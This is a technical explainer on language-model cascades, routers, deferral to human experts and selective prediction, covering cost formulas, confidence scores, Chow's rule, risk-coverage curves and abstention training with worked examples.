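# Model Cascades and Deferral to Human Experts in the Deployment of Language Models

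## Background: models of different cost and two meanings of "cascade"

In a model cascade, a cheap language model answers each question first, and a more expensive answerer, such as a larger model or a human expert, takes over when the first answer looks unreliable. Engineers build cascades because language models often differ far more in price than in accuracy. On some questions, every model makes enough mistakes that the operator would rather have a person decide or give no answer.

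Khan Academy, an online-learning organisation, provides an example of this choice. In some of its high-school mathematics assessments, a chatbot asks students to explain their reasoning, and someone then has to decide whether the conversation meets a given criterion in the marking guide. Each decision is a query, meaning one question or task given to the system. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, collected 2,100 of these decisions from three expert raters and six language models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, matched the raters' majority verdict 91.7% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, a large model from the same company, matched it 92.9% of the time. Individual raters went against the majority in 213 of 6,300 ratings, or 3.4%, which slightly understates their disagreement because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority.

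Prices are much further apart. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page lists the company's current small model at $0.10 per million tokens of input and $0.50 per million tokens of output for prompts of ordinary length (a token is a word or a piece of one). Its *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists its large model at $8 and $40. If one marking decision takes 2,000 tokens of input and 200 of output, it costs $0.0003 with the small model and $0.024 with the large one, eighty times as much. Burleigh's raters took a median of 4.1 seconds per decision, which costs about $0.034 at an assumed wage of $30 an hour, excluding training, breaks and the wait for a free rater.

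A system that receives this query can do four things:

- return the small model's answer;
- pass the query to the large model;
- pass the query to a person;
- return no answer of its own, which is called abstention.

Deferral means passing a query to another model or to a person, and the deferral rate is the share of queries passed on. In selective prediction, a single model either answers a query or abstains.

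### Confidence scores, thresholds and two ways to be good

To choose among these actions, the system needs some sign of whether the small model's answer is right. It can use a confidence score, a number meant to rise with the chance that an answer is correct. The score can come from the model itself. Burleigh had each small model give its verdict and then state, from 0 to 100, the probability that the verdict was correct. The system keeps answers that score at or above a threshold and defers the rest, an approach that goes back to Chow's 1970 rule for classifiers. The function that makes this decision is called the deferral rule.

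A score can be good in two ways, and it can easily have one without the other. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right: among answers with a score of 0.8, about 80% should be correct. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Suppose a model answers five queries with these scores:

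```
correct answers:  0.99  0.98  0.97
wrong answers:    0.95  0.94
```

Every correct answer outranks every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. But the average score is 0.966 and the model is right only 60% of the time, so it is poorly calibrated. This hardly matters for a cascade, since a threshold of 0.96 keeps the three correct answers and defers both wrong ones. However, the designer cannot treat the scores as probabilities of being correct, because a rule such as "defer everything below 90%" would defer nothing here. The designer has to find the threshold by trying values on queries with known answers, as Burleigh did for every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99. A score of 0.6 on all five answers would be perfectly calibrated but useless for a cascade, because it gives no basis for choosing which answers to defer.

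Real confidence scores vary a lot in quality. In Burleigh's data, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an AUROC of 0.857, GPT-5.4-nano 0.757 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.678. The Gemini model produced only three distinct confidence values over all 2,100 decisions, nearly always close to 100%, and no threshold made its cascade as accurate as the large model. The cascade from Haiku to Opus did much better, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.802, against 0.819 for Opus alone, at 76% lower cost.

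Even a high AUROC does not guarantee that deferral helps. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) shows that a score may be low because the query is hard for every model, in which case the operator pays for a second wrong answer.

### What a cascade costs

In a deferral cascade with two models, the small model answers every query. If its score falls below the threshold, the large model answers the same query and its answer replaces the first one. The operator therefore pays for the small model every time and for the large model only on the deferred share:

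average cost = c₁ + D × c₂

Here c₁ is the small model's cost per query, c₂ the large model's, and D the deferral rate. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024), a standard source for the deferral sense of "cascade" in language modelling, gives the formula in this form. With the marking prices above and a deferral rate of 20%, the average cost per query is $0.0003 + 0.2 × $0.024 = $0.0051. A million decisions cost $5,100, compared with $24,000 if the large model handles them all.

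A cascade is cheaper than always calling the large model as long as D is below 1 − c₁/c₂. At a price ratio of eighty, the system could defer 98% of its queries and still save a little. The limit is 90% at a ratio of ten, roughly the per-token price gap Burleigh gives between GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4, and 50% at a ratio of two.

All this assumes that the confidence score costs next to nothing, but some scores are expensive. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) examines one that requires ten answers from the small model, to measure how far they disagree in meaning. Let k be the number of answers, D the deferral rate, and γ the large model's price as a multiple of one small-model answer. The cascade then costs k + D × γ per query, which is less than the large model alone only if γ is greater than k/(1 − D). With ten answers, the large model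 must cost more than 11.1 times as much as the small one at a 10% deferral rate, and 14.3 times as much at 30%. One pair of models in the paper differed in size by a factor of about twelve, and the paper concludes that this pair is uneconomic however good the score. That is slightly too strong, because by the paper's own formula such a pair saves money if the cascade defers fewer than one query in six, though that is a tight limit. The problem is easy to miss under a simpler accounting in the same paper, which treats the ten answers as one unit and adds that unit to the cost of the always-large system as well, so that a cascade can never cost more than the large model alone.

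Average waiting time is also linear in the deferral rate, as *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) points out, but a user whose query goes to the large model waits longer than the average because both models run in turn. In the same paper's comparison, sending every query straight to the large model, Qwen3 235B-A22B, beat all three cascades once an error cost more than $0.10, provided that the cost of waiting was low. If this result carries over to newer models, cascades built purely to save money suit work where mistakes are nearly harmless.

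In longer cascades, each further stage likewise adds its own cost times the share of queries that reach it. Using more than two models seldom helps. Bouchard optimised cascades from a pool of eight models on five benchmarks with nine confidence scores. Two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and at most 0.43 points in the others. Making a person the last stage raises the cost much more. A specialist who needs ten minutes at $60 an hour costs $10 per query, so passing on just 1% of queries adds ten cents to the average cost per query, about twenty times what the two models in the marking example cost together.

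### Cascades and routers

A router also chooses between models, but before any of them has answered. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys both routers and cascades. RouteLLM, one of the routers it covers, is trained on people's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers and predicts from the query alone whether a strong model would beat a weak one. FrugalGPT is largely a cascade. It calls models in a fixed order learned in advance and uses a small separate model's score for each answer to determine whether to stop.

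Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, describe routing and cascading in the same mathematical terms. Their router estimates each model's quality q and cost c on the query and picks the model with the highest q − λc, where λ is the weight given to cost. A cascade applies the same test after each answer, with revised estimates. In their example, two models start with estimated qualities of 0.5 and 0.8. The first model runs and produces a very long answer with 30% confidence, so the system lowers its quality estimates to 0.3 and 0.6 and raises its cost estimates to 1 and 2. Continuing would include the cost of both models. With λ = 1, stopping is worth 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 and continuing is worth 0.6 − 3 = −2.4, so the cascade stops and returns the low-confidence answer. With λ = 0.1, the values are 0.2 for stopping and 0.3 for continuing,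 so the second model runs. A router would have had to choose using the original estimates, before seeing the first model's answer.

A router doesn't run the small model on the queries it sends to the large one, so its average cost is (1 − D) × c₁ + D × c₂, plus the cost of running the router. In the marking example, the saving over a cascade is D × c₁, or six thousandths of a cent per query, so seeing the small model's answer first adds very little to the cost. The saving becomes substantial when the small model costs half as much as the large one, or when the score has to be computed from ten answers.

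A router cannot switch models after making its choice, while an ordinary cascade must go through its models in order. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore proposed cascade routing, in which the system may stop after any answer or call whichever model looks best next. They report gains of up to 8% on RouterBench, a collection of routing tasks, and 14% on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) describes a system that learns this kind of policy by reinforcement learning (trial and reward).

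Authors use these terms inconsistently. Pishehvar and colleagues write "routing" for a system that always runs the small model first, which makes it a cascade, and many authors say "escalation" where others say "deferral". The reliable way to tell a cascade from a router is to check whether the system already has an answer when it decides where to send the query.

### The other meaning: programs that sample text

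Two years before Gupta and colleagues used the same main title, Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022) used "cascade" in a different sense in *Language Model Cascades*, a position paper written mostly by Google researchers for a workshop on reasoning systems. They explain on the project page that they coined the term for a framework in which programs chain language models with themselves, with each other and with outside tools.

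The framework builds on probabilistic programming. A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that can also draw values at random and condition on an observation, which means keeping only the runs that agree with a known fact. In an example from *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (Garg, Israel and colleagues, 2026), a program flips two fair coins, X and Y, observes that Y is true, and returns "X or Y". The observation rules out two of the four combinations of X and Y, those in which Y is false, and each of the other two now has a probability of one half.

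Dohan and colleagues apply this to text. Their cascade is a probabilistic program in which some of the random values are strings, and a language model supplies the probabilities. The basic case has a question, a thought and an answer. In outline:

```
question  = the query
thought   = a string sampled from the model, given the question
answer    = a string sampled from the model, given the question and the thought
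```

This is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, restated as a probability model. With Q for the question, T for the thought and A for the answer, the probability of an answer is a sum over every thought that might lead to it:

p(A | Q) = Σ p(A | T, Q) × p(T | Q), summed over all T

Summing over all possible strings is infeasible, so practical methods approximate the sum. The most common method keeps only the most probable thought. Another, self-consistency, samples several thoughts with their answers and returns the most frequent answer. For example, if three sampled thoughts about a student's conversation end in "met", "met" and "not met", the method returns "met".

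The verifier program adds one more variable, V, which is 1 if the thought is a valid argument for the answer and the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. The idea of a separate checking model comes from Cobbe and colleagues, who in 2021 trained one to filter solutions to mathematics problems. In the program of Dohan and colleagues the model first samples K thoughts, each with its answer. The program then computes for each sample the probability that the verifier judges it valid:

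r = p(V = 1 | A, Q)

It returns the answer with the largest r. For multi-step reasoning, the program can place a verifier after each thought and condition on every verifier's output being 1, so a chain with a bad intermediate step loses probability even if its final answer looks fine.

Several other techniques can be described in the same way. In selection-inference, one call to the model picks the relevant facts from a list and the next draws a conclusion from them, and the two calls can repeat. The Self-Taught Reasoner, a training method, can be seen as filling in missing data. When a training question has an answer but no reasoning, the method samples thoughts until one leads to the known answer, then trains the model on the result. A call to a calculator or a web browser is a line in the program.

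The paper's one experiment, now of historical interest, is a game of Twenty Questions in which "Alice" knows a concept and "Bob" asks yes-or-no questions to find it. Dohan and colleagues simulated both players with LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. They sampled 50 conversations for each of 40 concepts, with a limit of ten questions rather than twenty. They began each of Bob's turns with the words "Is the concept" and masked the secret word in Alice's replies. They report that the model solved 29% of the tasks, but their appendix lists 11 solved concepts out of 40, which is 27.5%. They call the solved concepts the least abstract ones, although the list includes "love" and "beauty" as well as "apple" and "cow". They do not state how many of the 50 conversations had to succeed for a concept to count as solved, and they do not compare the result with any other method.

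Dohan and colleagues do not study cost savings or passing hard queries to larger models. They set no threshold for deferral and measure neither a deferral rate nor a price. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless list the paper among examples of cascading in language processing.

Later work in this line still uses probabilistic programming. In *Self-Steering Language Models*, Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) had a large model write a short program for each task, which a group of small models then carried out. On tightly constrained writing tasks, a small model with one billion parameters matched and sometimes beat much larger models. This method exploits the price gap between models, but it reverses the order of a deferral cascade, because the large model is called first, on every task, and the small ones then do most of the work.

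### A deferral cascade written as a program

The two senses are still compatible. A deferral cascade is a short program of the kind that Dohan and colleagues describe, with a verifier in the middle:

```
answer = a string sampled from the small model, given the question
v      = the estimated probability that the answer is correct
if v is at least t:   return answer
otherwise:            return a string sampled from the large model
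```

Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023) built almost exactly this in *AutoMix*. Their small model answers a question about a passage of text. The same model then receives the passage, the question and its own answer, and judges several times whether the answer is correct. The share of "correct" judgements is v. In one example, the passage dates the first tea-drinking, by the emperor Shen Nong, to about 2737 B.C. Llama 2 13B answered that he drank it in 1990, then rejected that answer when checking it against the passage. Across five datasets and five models, Aggarwal and colleagues report cutting computing cost by more than half for comparable performance. They also tried a more elaborate deferral rule that treats v as a noisy measure of the query's difficulty. From as few as 50 examples, this rule can learn to stop deferring queries that no model can solve.

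In a deferral cascade, the verifier has to score single answers to different questions on a common scale. This is harder than ranking several answers to one question, as it does in the program of Dohan and colleagues. Suppose the verifier gives the right answer to an easy question 0.9 and a wrong one 0.7, and gives the right answer to a hard question 0.4 and a wrong one 0.2. It ranks the right answer higher both times, but a threshold of 0.5 would accept the wrong answer to the easy question and defer the right answer to the hard one. A verifier's success at choosing the best of several samples is therefore weak evidence that it will work as a deferral rule.

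The program also needs a cost variable, which Dohan and colleagues did not need. It starts at c₁ plus the price of the verifier's judgements, and increases by c₂ whenever v is below t. If the judgements are free, its average over many queries is c₁ + D × c₂, the formula for the deferral cascade. A human expert can replace the large model in the last line, just as a calculator or a browser can supply a string from outside the model. In that case, c₂ is the expert's fee.

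## Selective prediction: answering only when the answer is likely to be right

In selective prediction, a single model either answers or abstains, and no other model or person answers the questions it declines. The idea is much older than language models. In a 1957 paper, C. K. Chow studied machines that read printed characters (reprinted in Agrawala, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977), and in 1970 he published the general rule for when such a machine should refuse to decide.

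### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and an abstention costs d, a number between 0 and 1. Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right. Then:

expected cost of answering = p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

expected cost of abstaining = d

The system should answer only when p, its chance of being right, is at least 1 − d, where d is the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of a wrong answer. Under that condition, the expected cost of answering is no higher than the cost of abstaining. One query's outcome doesn't change the costs of any other, so following this rule on each query also gives the lowest expected total cost. If a wrong answer costs $50 and an abstention costs $5, then d is 5/50 = 0.1, and the system should answer only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right.

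The rule also works as a scoring scheme. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 − τ points for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and zero for an abstention, where τ is the confidence the user requires. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is p − τ, so answering is better than abstaining when p is above τ. This is Chow's rule with d = 1 − τ. At τ = 0.85, a right answer adds 0.15 points and a mistake subtracts 0.85, so it takes almost six right answers to make up for one mistake. If mistakes and abstentions both score zero, a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing.

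All of this assumes that the system has the true value of p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, as a language model's usually do. The costs can be just as hard to estimate. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of a self-driving system, where it is hard to quantify the cost of handing control back to the driver or of failing to do so. Their alternative is to try many thresholds and look at the results.

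### The risk-coverage curve

Two numbers describe the result of any threshold. Coverage is the share of queries that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Here are ten queries in order of the model's confidence:

```
confidence:  0.98  0.95  0.93  0.90  0.84  0.77  0.70  0.62  0.55  0.40
answer:      right right right wrong right right wrong right wrong wrong
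```

Three thresholds give three points:

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 16.7% |
| none | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. In this example, it stays at zero up to 30% coverage, then jumps to 25% when the system accepts the fourth answer. It falls to 16.7% at 60% coverage, then climbs unevenly to 40%, the model's error rate when it answers every query. With thousands of queries, the curve is mostly smooth except at the far left, where each point still depends on only a few answers.

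Judging a system requires both numbers. The accepted-error rate, which counts wrong answers as a share of all queries, is 10% at the middle threshold, but a system can lower it by declining queries at random. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first model's accepted-error rate is 0.05%, against 8% for the second, but it answers only 4.95% of all questions correctly, against 72%. Neither figure shows which model is better at deciding when to abstain, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

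*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits the curve to a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener and describes two ways to use it. An operator can set a maximum risk and look for the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest risk. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the first approach to deep neural networks, with a method that picks a confidence threshold to keep the risk below a chosen limit with high probability (a later section covers such guarantees). Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, mislabelled about 6.5% of the test images when it labelled all of them. With the limit set at 1%, it labelled 78.6% of the images and got 0.92% of those wrong. They used the network's highest output for any class as the confidence score.

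### What the area under the curve measures

Researchers often summarize the curve with one number, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. It is the average of the selective risks for the most confident answer alone, the two most confident answers, and so on through the whole list. For the ten queries above, the AURC is 0.189.

The area depends both on how often the model is right and on how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. If the same model ranked all six of its right answers above its four wrong ones, the risk would stay at zero for the first six answers. The last four would still add errors, making the area 0.113, the lowest possible with four wrong answers out of ten.

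A stronger model gets nine answers right, and its only mistake is its fourth most confident answer. Three of its nine right answers rank above the mistake, so its AUROC is 0.33, worse than ranking at random. Its AURC of 0.110 is still better than the perfect ranker's because it makes fewer mistakes.

This happens with real models too. Zhang and colleagues trained three language models only for accuracy, then measured AURC and AUROC with four confidence scores on three sets of questions. The AURC improved in 28 of the 36 cases, and in many of those the AUROC got worse. A lower AURC is still useful to an operator, because fewer errors are better whatever the reason. But it is not evidence that the confidence scores have become better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a comparison of AURCs should include each model's accuracy at full coverage.

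### Training a model on the curve

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, used reinforcement learning with a new reward to train language models directly to lower the AURC. Their models write some reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

The reward comes from rewriting the AURC as a sum over mistakes. A mistake at position k in the confidence ranking raises the selective risk at every position from k down to the last, N. Its weight is therefore

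1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/N

In a list of ten answers ranked by confidence, a mistake in the most confident answer has a weight of 2.93 and a mistake in the least confident has a weight of 0.1. Luo and colleagues give each right answer its weight as a reward and each wrong answer its weight as a penalty. If they only penalized mistakes, a lucky guess would count the same as a confident right answer. Ranking the whole dataset after every update would be too slow, so they rank 1,536 responses at a time, with 32 responses to each of 48 questions.

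They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on one of two datasets. The first has 20,000 HotPotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the necessary paragraphs removed. The second has 15,000 mathematics problems from BigMath. They compared their reward with one for accuracy alone and with a calibration reward, which also penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). "Other tasks" in the table are question sets outside the training subject.

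| Reward | HotPotQA: AURC | HotPotQA: accuracy at 10% coverage | HotPotQA: AURC on other tasks | BigMath: AURC | BigMath: AURC on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 | 46.0% | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Accuracy | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Calibration | 0.51 | 53.5% | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Selective prediction | 0.44 | 66.0% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

The new reward gave the best result in every column. It also did better with Llama-3.1-8B trained on HotPotQA, though by a smaller margin, at 0.41 against 0.43 for the calibration reward. But calibration was worse under the new reward, so the model that was best at selecting answers was not the best calibrated. On HotPotQA, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.24 with the new reward and 0.05 with the calibration reward.

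Luo and colleagues controlled for accuracy by comparing the three trained models only on questions that all three got right or all three got wrong. Their model's average confidence was 0.89 on the right answers and 0.52 on the wrong ones, compared with 0.45 and 0.39 for the model trained with the calibration reward. The wider gap suggests that the confidence scores improved, not only the answers, although a model could widen the gap by spreading out its scores without changing their order.

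However, another of their experiments makes the gain look smaller. It replaced the stated confidence with the share of eight responses that agree on the answer. With this agreement score, the model trained only for accuracy scored 0.37 on HotPotQA, and the specially trained model scored 0.35. Both are better than the 0.44 that the specially trained model reached with its stated confidence. The new reward therefore mainly makes the stated confidence more useful, which avoids the need to generate eight responses. An operator who can generate eight responses gets most of the benefit without the new reward.

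Luo and colleagues also simulated a high-stakes use with MedQA, a set of medical examination questions on which all the trained models were right 57% to 59% of the time. They aimed for 75% accuracy among the answered questions, choosing confidence thresholds on 1,272 questions and testing them on 1,273 others. The accuracy-trained model could not reach the target at any threshold. The calibration-trained model answered 1.4% of the test questions (about 18) with 72.2% accuracy, and the new model answered 3.0% (about 38) with 78.9%. The calibration-trained model would have passed the target if one more of its answers had been right. The new model's threshold was already at 1.0, the highest confidence it can state, so an operator could not have raised it to reduce errors.

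Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, report the opposite result for the same reward. They adapted it to their own training set-up, again with Qwen2.5-7B, and it did worse than the calibration reward in all four comparisons. Its AURC was 0.217 against 0.193 on mathematics, and 0.086 against 0.061 after training on HotPotQA. They were comparing it with their own method, and the adaptation may not have suited it. Still, the advantage that Luo and colleagues found evidently depends on details of the training.

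The paper's own method targets a particular risk instead of the whole curve. During training, it finds the threshold that gives the highest coverage at a chosen risk, such as 5%, in the current batch. It then rewards right answers with confidence above the threshold and wrong answers with confidence below it. If the threshold is 0.5, a right answer at 0.7 receives a reward of 0.04, and a right answer at 0.3 receives a penalty of 0.04. Further rewards encourage the model to use many different confidence values, because the threshold can't be set finely if the model uses only 0.8 and 0.9. On mathematics, coverage at 5% risk was 42.4% with this method, compared with 0.8% with the calibration reward.

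Rodriguez and Rohrbach also tested a simpler option, a model trained only for accuracy with a separately trained classifier to judge its answers. On those mathematics problems, it came close to the new method, with an AURC of 0.128 against 0.125, and reached 33.6% coverage at 5% risk. On HotPotQA, the new method did much better, with coverage of 74.7% against 14.2%.

### Trained abstention or a threshold?

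The models discussed so far always produce an answer, and the operator sets the threshold. Another approach is to train the model to write "I don't know". TruthRL, a leading method, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a mistake. Zhang and colleagues asked where the benefit of such training comes from.

A model trained to abstain has one fixed coverage, so they set the threshold of an ordinary model to answer the same share of questions and compared the selective risks. They then split the risk into parts. Let r₀ be the error rate of the original model when it answers everything, and C the coverage. G is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right ones it spoiled, divided by the number of questions answered. W is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. Then:

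selective risk = r₀/C − G − W × (1 − C)/C

The model gets four of the ten queries from earlier wrong, so r₀ is 0.4. A threshold of 0.75 gives a coverage of 0.6, and three of the four declined answers are wrong, so W is 0.75. The threshold doesn't change any answers, so G is zero. The risk is 0.667 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.167, as in the table. If training had taught the model the answer to the fourth query, G would be 1/6 and the risk would be zero. But the model would still decline the same four queries, so its abstention decisions would be no better.

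Zhang and colleagues ran the comparison with three models of seven or eight billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. TruthRL had an average selective risk of 26.9%. The untrained models had 31.3% with a threshold on semantic entropy, a score based on how far ten sampled answers differ in meaning. But W was almost the same, at 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for the threshold. The whole advantage came from G, which averaged 5.1 percentage points. When the threshold used the average probability of the words in the answer, a weak confidence score, W was 59.5%, so a comparison against that score alone would have made TruthRL look much better at abstaining. Zhang and colleagues point out that Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary classifiers in 2023.

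In computing W, each abstention is scored by whether the original model answered correctly, because a model that writes "I don't know" leaves no answer to check. If training taught the model the correct answer but the model withheld it, the abstention would wrongly count as good.

If better answering is the main benefit, an operator can train for accuracy alone and add a threshold afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. At matched coverage, the average risk was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and the risk was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The average advantage came entirely from one model, Qwen3-8B, where the risk was 5.05 points lower. On the other two models it was 0.3 points higher, which is about equal. Even when the results are about equal, the threshold has the advantage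 that the operator can adjust it. Retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

Terven and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about trained abstention in the same month. They trained four versions of Qwen3-14B, with three random seeds each, to answer or abstain under the scoring scheme described above. They tested them on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz set that Zhang and colleagues also used, and averaged the score over τ = 0.65 and τ = 0.85. The best version scored 0.009 per question. The original model scored 0.024 with a threshold on its own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true, adjusted on 500 questions with known answers. None of their changes to the training gave a reliable improvement.

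The papers disagree on whether training a model to abstain beats applying a threshold to the model it started from. Zhang and colleagues found that it does, because the trained model gives better answers, while Terven and colleagues found no advantage. The amount of training probably explains much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues trained on 5,000 or 10,000 questions per dataset and went through them eight times, while Terven and colleagues used 504 questions. Terven and colleagues also note that, under their reward, when every sampled response to a question is an answer, changing τ shifts all the scores equally and the model learns nothing about when to abstain. Given these limitations, their result is weak evidence against abstention training in general.

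The best trained version in Terven and colleagues' experiment answered an average of 27.6% of questions and was wrong on 22.1% of those, while the threshold system answered 20.2% and was wrong on 23.0%. The trained model looks better on these averages, but it scored lower because it hardly reacted to τ. Its coverage fell by only two percentage points when τ rose from 0.65 to 0.85, while the threshold system's fell from 40.2% to 0.1%. Being right about 78% of the time gains points on average at the lower value of τ but loses them at the higher one. Zhang and colleagues also found that a trained model's coverage is difficult to control.

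Both papers also favour a separate judge of the answers. Terven and colleagues trained a copy of the model to predict whether a given answer was right, without changing the answering model. On TriviaQA, coverage rose to 30.9% and selective risk fell to 14.5%, for a score of 0.042. But when they applied this selector unchanged to Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, 43% of the accepted answers were wrong and the score was −0.012, lower than the zero it would have scored by refusing every question. Zhang and colleagues trained a new model and fitted a new probe for each dataset, so their results don't show how well a threshold works on unfamiliar questions.

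Training can also improve a model's decision about when to answer without improving its answers. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose, before attempting a problem, between solving it and handing it to a stronger system. They scored the choices with macro F1, which weights both kinds of decision equally and has a maximum of 1. On mathematics, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 0.51 to 0.80, while its ability to solve the problems stayed the same. Here, too, the untrained model came close, reaching 0.78 with a threshold on agreement among five answers. The trained model's advantage was mainly that it needed only about 151 tokens to decide and did not have to solve the problem first.

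The sensible starting point for an operator is a model trained for accuracy, with a good confidence score and an adjustable threshold. Abstention training gives the operator less control, so it is worthwhile only if it beats that combination at the same coverage, which it has so far done only in some settings.

### The cost of a declined query

Coverage and selective risk describe only the queries that the system answers. In the MedQA test, the best model answered about 38 questions and declined about 1,235. If a doctor spent five minutes on each declined question, the work would take about 103 hours, which the 78.9% accuracy figure does not reflect.

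In Chow's rule, d has to account for all of this. Suppose a person's time counts as a loss of 0.05 on a scale where a wrong answer is a loss of 1. With d = 0.05, the system answers only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. But if the person also gets 10% of the declined queries wrong, the expected loss from each abstention is 0.15, and the system should answer when it is at least 85% likely to be right. The rule also uses the same d for every query, although the queries a model declines tend to be hard, and some will take a person much longer than others. Under the scoring scheme of Terven and colleagues, refusing all 500 of their Natural Questions queries scores better than using the selector, but only because the scheme doesn't penalize leaving people without the answers they need.

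## When passing a question to a larger model reduces error

When a model can only answer or abstain, the choice depends on how likely its answer is to be right. If it can also pass the question to a larger model, the larger model's chance of being right matters just as much. Deferral helps only if the larger model's answer is likely to be better, and by enough to justify the price of the second call.

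### The best possible deferral rule

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out which rule gives the lowest combined cost of errors and calls to the large model. Let p₁ be the chance that the small model's answer to a query is right, and p₂ the same chance for the large model. Let c be the cost of calling the large model, measured in errors: if an error costs the operator $1 and a call costs $0.024, c is 0.024. Then, for each query:

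expected cost of keeping the small model's answer = 1 − p₁

expected cost of deferring = (1 − p₂) + c

Deferring is cheaper when (1 − p₂) + c is less than 1 − p₁, which rearranges to

p₂ − p₁ > c

The system should therefore defer when the large model's chance of being right, p₂, exceeds the small model's, p₁, by more than the cost of the call, c. The cost of the small model's answer doesn't affect the decision, because the system has already incurred it. As with Chow's rule, choosing the lower-cost option on each query also minimizes the total cost. Chow's rule is the special case in which the next answerer is always right (p₂ = 1), so the condition becomes 1 − p₁ > c.

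An operator with a fixed budget can rank the queries by p₂ − p₁ and defer from the top until the money runs out. Here are four queries:

| Query | p₁ (small model) | p₂ (large model) | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

If the operator can defer two queries, the best choices are B and D, which add 0.77 right answers on average. A threshold on the small model's confidence would select C and D, where p₁ is lowest, and add only 0.60. Query C is hard for both models, so deferring it adds little.

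Some wrong decisions matter much more than others, because the loss from each is the distance between p₂ − p₁ and c. With c = 0.04, deferring query A loses only 0.02, while keeping query D loses 0.51. A deferral rule can therefore be inaccurate on queries where the models are nearly equal, as long as it identifies those where they differ a lot.

### When the small model's confidence is enough

The best rule uses p₂, but the system has to decide whether to defer before the large model has run. Most cascades therefore use only an estimate of p₁. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that this performs as well as the best rule if the estimate is accurate and ranking the queries by p₁ gives the same order as ranking them by p₁ − p₂. The second condition means that the gain from deferring is always larger where the small model is less likely to be right.

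The gain, p₂ − p₁, rises as p₁ falls if the large model has the same error rate on every kind of query. If p₂ is always 0.9, for example, the gain is 0.9 − p₁. The gain can also rise when both models are less accurate on the same queries. If p₂ = 0.5 + p₁/2, the gain is (1 − p₁)/2, which still rises as p₁ falls. But the gain shrinks when p₂ falls faster than p₁, as it does between queries B and C in the table, where p₁ falls by 0.30 and p₂ by 0.47.

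### Specialists, noisy labels and changed data

Jitkrittum and colleagues identified three situations in which a confidence threshold does badly and tested each one on image classifiers.

The large model may be a specialist, such as an expert on dog breeds. Suppose half of 100 pictures show dogs. The small model labels 70% of the dog pictures and 60% of the others correctly, while the specialist labels 95% of the dog pictures but only 30% of the others correctly. The small model alone gets 65 pictures right. A confidence threshold that defers half of the pictures sends the specialist the ones without dogs, because the small model's confidence is lower on them, and the total falls to 35 + 15 = 50. Deferring the dog pictures instead raises the total to 47.5 + 30 = 77.5.

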